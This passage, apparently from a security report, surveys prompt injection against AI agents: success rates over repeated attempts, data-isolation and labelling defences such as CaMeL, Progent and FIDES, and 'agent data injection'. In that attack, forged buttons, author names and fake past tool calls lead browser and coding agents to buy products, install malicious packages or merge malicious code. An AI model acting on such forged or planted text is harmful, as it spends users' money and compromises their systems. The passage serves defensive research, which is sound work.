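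If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain. The observed rate is lower because, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, successes cluster in the weak scenarios. Suppose a test has $m$ scenarios and a single attempt in scenario $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$. If the attempts within each scenario are independent, the average chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

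$$P_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

A scenario with $p_j = 0$ adds nothing to this sum, however many attempts the attacker makes. Since 78.6 per cent is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, Opus 4.6 probably followed planted instructions in 11 scenarios and resisted every attempt in the other three. If each attempt had a 22.7 per cent chance of success in those 11 scenarios and no chance in the other three, the formula would give 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent for 200, as reported.

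The real scenarios surely varied more than that. Two hundred failures also do not prove that a scenario is immune, because an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of failing 200 times in a row.

Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent, or 8 out of 14. With them in place, the attacker appears to have failed in three more scenarios but still succeeded in eight. A company choosing an agent would want to know which eight, because the average doesn't show whether its own use is among them.

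In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards, but this does not show that coding agents are safe in general. Coding again looked safer than computer use on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.3 per cent of coding cases, 4.1 per cent of computer-use cases and no cases of other tool use. Against Shade, however, coding was the weaker area for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Which tasks are most dangerous depends partly on where attackers have put their effort.

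The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for an even older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Assuming independence is therefore a fair approximation for a handful of attempts, but for 100 or more it greatly overstates the risk in the average scenario. In the weakest scenarios, an attacker needs far fewer attempts than the average suggests.

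### What a low rate means in use

For one user, a low rate means an accidental encounter with an attack will probably do no harm. Suppose one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to an attack and 0.4 per cent of these attacks succeed, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on the enlarged benchmark. The risk per task would be four in a million, and someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year.

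That estimate does not apply when an attacker targets a specific user. A criminal who knows that a company's assistant pays invoices can send it 15 different emails, so the 15-attempt figure is the better guide. If the assistant resembles one of the weak scenarios, even that figure is far too low.

On the same assumptions, a service that handles ten million tasks a day would suffer about 40 successful attacks a day, and still about ten with Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1 per cent. The assumed exposure could easily be ten times too high or too low, and the benchmark's attacks are better than most of those planted on real websites. Real losses would also come in clusters rather than at a steady daily rate, because attackers reuse texts that work.

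The provider of such a service therefore has to plan for some attacks to succeed. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that training has made the attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where one successful attack could cause irreversible damage. He was commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, they would support an upper limit of about 0.05 per cent on the success rate of similar attempts. That limit would not apply to a better attack, as the two versions of Shade show.

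These rates are not evidence of how agents handle attacks that contain no instruction, because each test plants an instruction and checks whether the agent carries it out. An agent that followed none of the planted instructions could still pay a forged invoice with the attacker's account number, since the invoice contains no instruction to refuse.

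## Separating untrusted data and tracking where it goes

Some defences use ordinary software around the model to keep untrusted text away from important decisions, or to track it through the job and keep it out of sensitive places. The software treats harmless and hostile emails alike, so these defences don't depend on a model recognising an attack.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so each of their designs limits what the agent can do.

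### Control flow and data flow

An agent's control flow is which actions it takes, in what order and under what conditions. Its data flow is the path that values take into those actions. In the invoice job, the control flow is to search the mailbox, open the attachment, look up the supplier and pay. The data flow carries the amount and account number from the attachment to the bank transfer.

A planted instruction to make a test payment attacks the control flow, because it adds an action. A false account number attacks the data flow instead. The agent takes the same four steps in the same order but sends the money to the wrong place. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a similar attack using an invoice with an attacker's account number, and note that it needs no malicious instruction.

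*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) says an agent has control-flow integrity if the plan it follows depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Tool results may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but they cannot add a branch. The definition does not restrict the values that go into each action, so an agent can satisfy it and still send a payment to an attacker's account.

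### Planning before reading

The simplest way to protect control flow is the plan-then-execute design. The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and the runtime refuses any call not on the list. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. An attacker who plants an instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient but can still control the body of the email.

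In the invoice job, this design would block the test payment but not a false account number.

A stricter design suits jobs with many documents. If a user wants all of this month's invoices forwarded to the accounts department, the runtime gives each file to a separate model that can only answer whether the file is an invoice. The runtime then forwards the files that the model identifies as invoices. An attacker can still get a malicious file forwarded, as they could by sending a fake invoice, but the file cannot make the agent read or send anything else.

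### A reader without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

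1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model directs the whole job without reading the email or the summary. Willison allows it to see the quarantined model's output only when that model picks from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks that its answer is on the list.

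Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. Two years later, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that it also leaves the data flow unprotected. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, but an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

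### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to directly restrict which tools an agent may call and which arguments it may use. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results arrive. Before a change takes effect, a solver, a program that compares the old and new rules mathematically, checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but one that adds any must be approved by a person or allowed by a setting chosen in advance.

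Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so Progent requests approval for those tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the rules tries to allow this, the solver detects a new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

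Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB. Only 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes writing such rules by hand, that the rules do not cover what the agent tells its user, and that hostile tool results could loosen them. The solver addresses the last problem if the approver is careful, but Progent can also be set to approve every expansion automatically, which would bring it back.

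Tightening the rules can be dangerous too. Suppose the rules allow transfers to any account while the agent looks for the invoice. The agent then reads a forged invoice, and the rule-writing model restricts transfers to the account number on it. This change removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval, and the agent can now pay only the attacker's account. Progent's rules specify which values are allowed but not where those values came from.

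### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control keeps track of where values came from. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to agents in a system called FIDES. The runtime attaches two labels to every piece of data:

- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". "Untrusted" is a taint label, meaning that the runtime carries it over to everything derived from the data.
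- The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

If data $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, its label is the combination of theirs:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For confidentiality, if $z$ is computed from $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both $x$ and $y$ may read $z$.

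Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply based on them, and {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} leaves only Alex. The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own.

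Labels are harder to track through a language model than through ordinary code, because the runtime can't determine which parts of the context influenced the output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and so is every later action by a model that has read the untrusted one. Keeping untrusted text in variables, as in the two-model design, avoids this problem because the planning model never reads that text.

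### The check before each action

Every tool call has one label for the decision to make the call and another for each argument. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check as follows. Let $\ell$ be the label on the decision to call tool $f$ and $\ell_i$ the label on argument $i$. The policy sets a limit $\pi_f$ for the decision and $\pi_i$ for each argument. The runtime allows the call if

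$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \text{ for every } i$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no more restrictive than". The label on the decision protects the control flow, and the labels on the arguments protect the data flow.

Two policies cover most cases. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action only if the decision to take it and any arguments that matter are trusted. The second allows it to send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

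For the invoice, the company might require that both the decision to pay and the account number be trusted. The values in the job have these labels:

| Value | Source | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The user's request | Trusted |
| Amount and account number on the invoice | An email attachment | Untrusted |
| Account number on file | The company's records | Trusted, if only authorised staff can change it |

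The check then works like this:

1. A model without tools extracts the account number from the attachment. The number keeps its taint label, even if the model reformats it.
2. The agent requests a transfer to that number. The policy requires a trusted account number, so the runtime stops the transfer.
3. The runtime compares the number with the one on file. If they match, it makes the transfer using the number on file, which is trusted.
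4. If they differ, the runtime shows the user both numbers and their sources, and pays only if the user approves.

A forged account number therefore always reaches step 4, but so does a genuine new number from a supplier that has changed banks. The user needs to confirm the change with the supplier through another channel, because rereading the email wouldn't show whether the change is real.

The amount is harder to protect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule that forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount is tainted. Under that rule, the assistant could never pay an ordinary invoice by itself, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The company would have to check the amount against a purchase order, set a maximum or ask the user each time.

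### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind. It combines the two-model design with labels. For the invoice, it would work in five steps:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
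3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the account number, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

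The program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email("Acme invoice")
invoice = ask_reader("Get the account number and amount", email)
record  = look_up_supplier("Acme")
if invoice.account == record.account:
    pay(record.account, invoice.amount)
```

The privileged model never sees the email, so an instruction in it cannot add a line to the program. Willison points out that the quarantined model can also be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company that provides the privileged model never receives the user's emails.

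Two later studies each reran CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with a rival system. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. At least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent, a higher rate than its developers reported. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks alone, where it completed 37.5 per cent with its policies switched on and about twice that share with them off.

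*SecureClaw* presents a competing system, so its designers had little reason to tune CaMeL well, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test bed. But the banking result compares CaMeL with and without its policies, so it is good evidence that the policies substantially reduce performance on these tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a gap in CaMeL's isolation. If a program fails, CaMeL tries again, and the new attempt depends on the previous error message. That message may contain untrusted data, but the new attempt starts without a taint label. The interpreter that checks the policies does not catch this because the retry happens outside it.

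### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to direct the work, one to query a database and one to send messages, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

The directing agent and the database agent followed their plans, but the directing agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan. The system as a whole therefore lacked control-flow integrity, even though each agent had it individually.

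Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeping the labels on the values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected separately, and none with the new channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with this fix, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

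### FIDES: planning one step at a time

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its plan before seeing any results. In FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time, so it can adapt as the work proceeds:

1. When a tool returns a result, the runtime checks the label on each field. The model sees the trusted fields, but only variable names in place of the untrusted ones.
2. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents.
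3. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable with the same taint label.
4. If the model needs to read the contents itself, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the runtime checks the labels against the policy.

In the invoice job, FIDES could show the model the supplier's record while hiding the text of the attachment.

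Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. After correcting cases that the test bed had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
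| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the loss in every area except travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

Attacks could still succeed against FIDES in practice, even though none did in these tests. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data would not have a list of those places. The tested policies also did not require a tool call's arguments to be trusted. They would have stopped an email from causing a new transfer, but not from supplying a false account number for a transfer that the user had requested. FIDES can require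 trusted arguments, but the published figures do not include the effect on the agent's performance.

Girrens and Wang's SPA checks arguments as well as decisions. Like CaMeL, it writes a complete plan, but it checks the labels through the whole plan before running any of it. No attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, but turning the checks on reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent. Most of the loss came from plans that used an untrusted tool result in an action that required trusted data, as paying an invoice does.

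### When untrusted text chooses between permitted actions

Untrusted text can influence an agent even if none of it ends up in a tool call. Suppose a user tells the agent to pay a contractor's monthly fee if the contractor's email confirms that the work is finished, and otherwise to hold the payment. The fee and account number come from the company's records, so they are trusted. But a dishonest contractor can get paid just by writing that the work is finished. The user authorised both actions, but the agent chose between them based on untrusted text.

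This is an implicit flow. FIDES does not fully prevent such flows, and Costa and colleagues argue that doing so would be too restrictive. For confidential data, it would stop an agent that had read a secret from calling any tool whose effects outsiders might see.

SPA does track implicit flows. It gives each action the label of the condition that led to it:

$$\ell_{\text{action}} = \ell_{\text{condition}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{arguments}}$$

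If the policy requires payments to be trusted, SPA would reject the contractor's payment, even though the user asked the agent to rely on the email.

FIDES offers a compromise in which the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the policy may allow an action based on that answer. An attacker cannot fit an instruction into a one-bit answer. But the contractor needs only a wrong answer, so this option is suitable only where a wrong answer would do little harm.

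The problem grows as plans get longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for many possible situations in advance. Its plans had 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

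Foerster and colleagues then attacked the plan's branches, a technique they call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step to close any cookie notice, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. Policies on arguments do little to stop this, because a click at a given point on the screen could do anything. The researchers also tried two cross-checks, one against the page's underlying code and one using a second model, and designed an attack to exploit the weaknesses of each.

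Choosing a branch often requires judgment. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data-flow integrity, but not judgment integrity.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that relies on users to do this, and admits he has not fully mastered Amazon's permission settings.

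Microsoft built a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP tools. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and choose or write a policy. To save work, Microsoft suggests deriving the policy from the notes that tool providers already attach, such as a note that a tool only reads data. This requires trusting the provider's description.

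Software can also help check the rules. The company still has to know what to require, but CaMeLoT, a system from Nikolaou and colleagues, can turn a requirement in plain English into a formal rule. It then checks every path through a CaMeL program against that rule before the program runs. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

### Labels that spread

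Labels only become more restrictive as data is combined, unless someone removes them. In a long job, nearly everything can end up tainted, and then the labels no longer distinguish anything. Researchers call this label creep, or label explosion.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how a label for sensitive data spreads through a group of agents. The agents had memory, so an agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the job. In the main tests, five agents shared a job of 20 tool calls. The researchers varied which agents could communicate directly and measured the share of tool calls that ended up labelled.

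With four sensitive tool calls, sending everything through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct communication, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three. Using more agents, or giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, also slowed the spread. But adding agents can create many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation did not include a language model, so it shows how labels move under these rules but not how many real tasks would fail.

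Someone therefore has to remove labels. In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' successor to FIDES, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes it trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsement covers everything in an email, including anything an attacker has hidden there.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each source influenced the output. That would slow the spread, but an estimate can be inaccurate, and an attacker could look for cases where it is wrong.

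### Fewer tasks or more questions

Kolluri and colleagues accept that these defences can reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent completes by up to 30 per cent, but they argue the usual comparison is unfair. Commercial agents often ask the user before each consequential action, and tests of ordinary agents count the completed tasks but not those questions.

They therefore measured how many tasks each agent could complete without asking the user anything. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks this way, while FIDES completed 50.1 per cent and Prudentia 59.1 per cent. By this measure, labels make an agent more useful, because an agent that uses them has to ask only when an action would break a rule.

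The argument is convincing for a company that would otherwise require approval for every payment, but less so for one that already lets its agent work unsupervised. It also depends on users approving the right actions. People who see many requests start to approve them without reading, so fewer requests may improve each decision, although Kolluri and colleagues did not test this with real users.

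How much these defences limit an agent depends on its work. In AgentDojo, 5 per cent of the office tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 44 per cent of the banking tasks. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what these defences are designed to prevent.

### Products that use labels

Microsoft has put information-flow control into several products, but users have to turn it on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In the announcement's example, an agent reads public bug reports, one of which tells it to post the contents of a password file. The agent may follow the instruction and read the file, but the runtime labels the contents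 private and blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment.

Agent Framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the mailbox tool therefore gets no protection from hostile emails, and no warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be "untrusted" instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled every tool.

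GitHub's MCP server has an option to label content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. This rule is simple, but it labels outside text as trusted if someone has copied it into a private project. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that makes the agent check these labels before it acts. The setting covers only some of GitHub's own tools and no other MCP servers, so a company that connected the agent to its mailbox and its bank would have to build the protection for those tools itself.

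## False data that poses as trusted data

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as a sender's name or the result of an earlier tool call. The agent then continues the user's task using the attacker's data. Choi and colleagues described the attack in July 2026. In their tests, GPT-5.2 followed almost none of the planted instructions but was misled by about half of the false data.

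The invoice assistant, for example, compares the account number on an invoice with the one in the company's records before it pays. Suppose an attacker emails a false invoice and includes text that looks like the result of that lookup, with the attacker's account number as the number on file. If the model takes this text for a real result, it skips the lookup, finds that the two numbers match and orders a transfer to the attacker, even though it has followed only its user's request.

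A false account number on its own is a simpler deception than agent data injection. The model correctly reads the number as the sender's claim, and checking the company's records would expose it. Agent data injection can also forge an entry that appears to come from those records.

### What the model mistakes the text for

Choi and colleagues divide an agent's context into instructions ($I$), trusted data ($D_T$) and untrusted data ($D_U$). Trusted data is what the tool or the agent produces by its own logic, such as tool names, field names and an email's sender address, but not the email's subject or body. "Trusted" describes where a value came from, so a trusted value can still mislead, as when a thief writes from a supplier's real mailbox.

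The attacker can only add text, $D_A$, to the untrusted part, which then becomes $D_U \| D_A$. Instruction injection succeeds when the model responds roughly as it would if that text were among its instructions:

$$\text{LLM}(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A,\,(D_T,\;D_U))$$

In agent data injection, the model responds as it would if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I,\,(D_T \| D_A,\;D_U))$$

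The left-hand sides are the same because the attacker writes to the same places in both attacks. The attacks differ in their effect on the user's task. A successful instruction injection makes the agent do something for the attacker, while a successful data injection lets it do what the user asked, but with the attacker's values. The injected data contains no instructions for a filter to detect, and the agent's actions pass a check on whether each one serves the user's request.

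### Why the punctuation does not have to match

An attacker can make part of an email's body look like a sender's address by imitating the punctuation that separates the two. In tool results, this punctuation is often the curly braces and quotation marks of JSON, a text format. Other markers separate one tool call from the next.

Programmers escape punctuation inside a field, often by putting a backslash before any quotation mark, so that a parser treats the mark as ordinary text. Tools that produce JSON do this, so a conventional program would read the attacker's email as a single message with odd punctuation in its body.

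A language model only infers the structure of the data, so an escaped quotation mark still looks much like a real one to it. The researchers call their technique probabilistic delimiter injection (a delimiter is a character or tag that marks where one piece of data ends and another begins). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a similar weakness in how models tell users from tools. The models inferred who was speaking from how the text sounded, even when its label contradicted this.

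False data can pass as trusted data even when it imitates the format only loosely. In tests with GPT-5.2, false JSON data succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases with escaped quotation marks, 43.3 per cent with curly quotation marks and 38.8 per cent with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. The shape of the whole record mattered more than the characters. Across six models, a complete fake record succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of cases, while stray fake fields that did not form a valid record succeeded in only 12 to 20 per cent.

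The attacker also has to know the agent's format. If the agent is open-source or runs on the user's own computer, anyone can read its code or watch its output. Other formats exist only on the provider's servers. Choi and colleagues used jailbreaks to make the models reveal these formats, but this does not always work. Woohyuk Choi, the study's first author, told The Hacker News that a company's smaller models tend to share a format with its larger ones and are easier to jailbreak.

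### Attacks on browsers and coding agents

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three main attacks on real products, each of which forged a different kind of trusted data.

The first attack forged the number of a button. A browser agent usually gives its model a simplified, numbered list of the page's buttons, links and text. The model picks a number, and ordinary software clicks the matching element. On a test shopping page, the researchers posted a product review containing a fake list entry for a "Read More" button, with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model picked that number to read more, so the software clicked "Buy Now" and bought the product.

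This attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three number the page's elements in order, so an attacker can work out the right number in advance. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack on Anthropic's product also works with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any in the study's tests. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives each element a random identifier when it reads the page, so an attacker who writes a review beforehand cannot know the identifier.

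The second attack forged an author's name. Developers often discuss errors on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can comment on a public project. A careful developer might tell a coding agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer suggests. Given this instruction, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generally refused commands from strangers. But the researchers posted one comment made to look like two, with the second appearing to come from a maintainer. All three agents accepted the supposed fix in it, which installed a malicious package.

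The third attack forged a step in the agent's own work. The user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. Normally the agent reads the author's description and then calls a tool to fetch the code. The researchers wrote a description that imitated this tool call and a result showing a harmless change to a login page. The same three coding agents concluded that they had already seen the code, so they approved it and moved to merge the real change, which contained a malicious script.

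Forging a past tool call gives an attacker the most freedom, because almost any check an agent makes leaves its result in the context as text. The false lookup in the invoice example would use this method.

The study also found that ChatGPT and Claude, each connected to a mailbox, named the wrong sender when the body of a message contained a fake second email. An agent with a rule to accept changes of bank details only from the supplier's address could therefore accept a change from someone else while appearing to follow the rule.

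### What the approval prompts left out

Some of these agents asked for permission before they acted, but their requests gave users too little information. Claude in Chrome asked to click on the shopping site but didn't name the button or give a reason. The coding agents showed the command they would run and an explanation the model had written after reading the false data. Claude Code, for instance, described the malicious package as one the maintainer had suggested. When it asked to merge the proposed change, it gave only the change's number.

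The developer would have seen the malicious script by opening the proposed change on GitHub, but had asked the agent to do the review so they wouldn't have to read the code. The prompt also gave no reason to be suspicious.

Better approval prompts could have stopped at least the first attack. The browser software kept its own table matching numbers to real page elements, which the review had not altered. It could have looked up the chosen number in that table and asked the user to approve a click on "Buy Now". The same principle would apply to the coding agents if the approval prompt took the commenter's name from GitHub's data instead of from the model's explanation.

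Choi told The Hacker News in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, and that the team had not heard of any shipped or planned fix. Nobody had publicly reported its use by criminals. The product demonstrations show that the attacks can work but do not include success rates.

### How often six models misread the data

Choi and colleagues first measured the attacks' success rates on models running without an agent. They built 157 test cases, of which 112 used JSON from sources such as calendars, emails and GitHub comments, and 45 used simplified web pages. Each model answered a question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

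| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

On web pages, the attacker could copy the real format exactly because the web agents in the study do not escape punctuation in page text. When the researchers replaced the square brackets around a button's number with dots, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 100 to 20 per cent. Inexact punctuation can work on web pages too, but less reliably than in JSON.

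Larger models were not consistently safer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted the web attacks much better than the smaller models in their families, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini. On JSON, all six models performed fairly similarly. These models are about a year old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models, though the later result with Opus 4.8 suggests that newer models are still vulnerable.

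### Random codes and removed punctuation

The random identifiers in Atlas suggested a more general defence. The runtime adds a random six-character code to the name of every field, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. On web pages, the runtime replaces each element's number with a random code. An attacker who writes an email before the runtime generates the code cannot include that code.

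In the tests without agents, random codes cut the attack's success rate on JSON to between 0 and 3 per cent. On web pages, the rate fell to zero if the attacker had no code or the wrong one. If the codes use lower-case letters and digits, there are $36^6$ (about 2.2 billion) possible codes, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

When the researchers gave the attacker the right code for a web page, the attack succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rate was 73 per cent, more than twice as high as with ordinary numbers. Perhaps a random code makes a fake button look more authentic. A leaked code can be worse than no code, so the runtime needs to generate new codes often. On JSON, attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time even with the right code.

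The researchers also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. The filter has to remove a wide range of characters because so many can pass for delimiters. Attack success rates fell to 0–3 per cent on JSON and 0–27 per cent on web pages. But web addresses and file paths use the same characters, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent on JSON, and from at least 98 per cent to 67–81 per cent on web pages. For the invoice assistant, such a filter might also damage a payment reference.

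### How the agent defences performed

To test complete agents, Choi and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo test bed. They used 96 of its user tasks, changed the tool results to JSON and wrote 108 data injection attacks. For comparison, they ran 935 of AgentDojo's existing instruction injection attacks. Every agent used GPT-5.2.

With no added defence, instruction injection succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases, or about two of the 935. Data injection succeeded in 49.1 per cent, or 53 of the 108. None of the added defences let through more than 0.7 per cent of the planted instructions, but their results against false data varied widely:

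| Defence | How it works | Data injection success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Only the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens tool results | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans first, and separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% | – |
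| Random identifiers | Field names carry a random code | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, no policies | A model without tools reads untrusted text | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal | The same, with labels and policies | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | Rules limit each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels also cover choices that depend on untrusted data | 0% | 36.5% |

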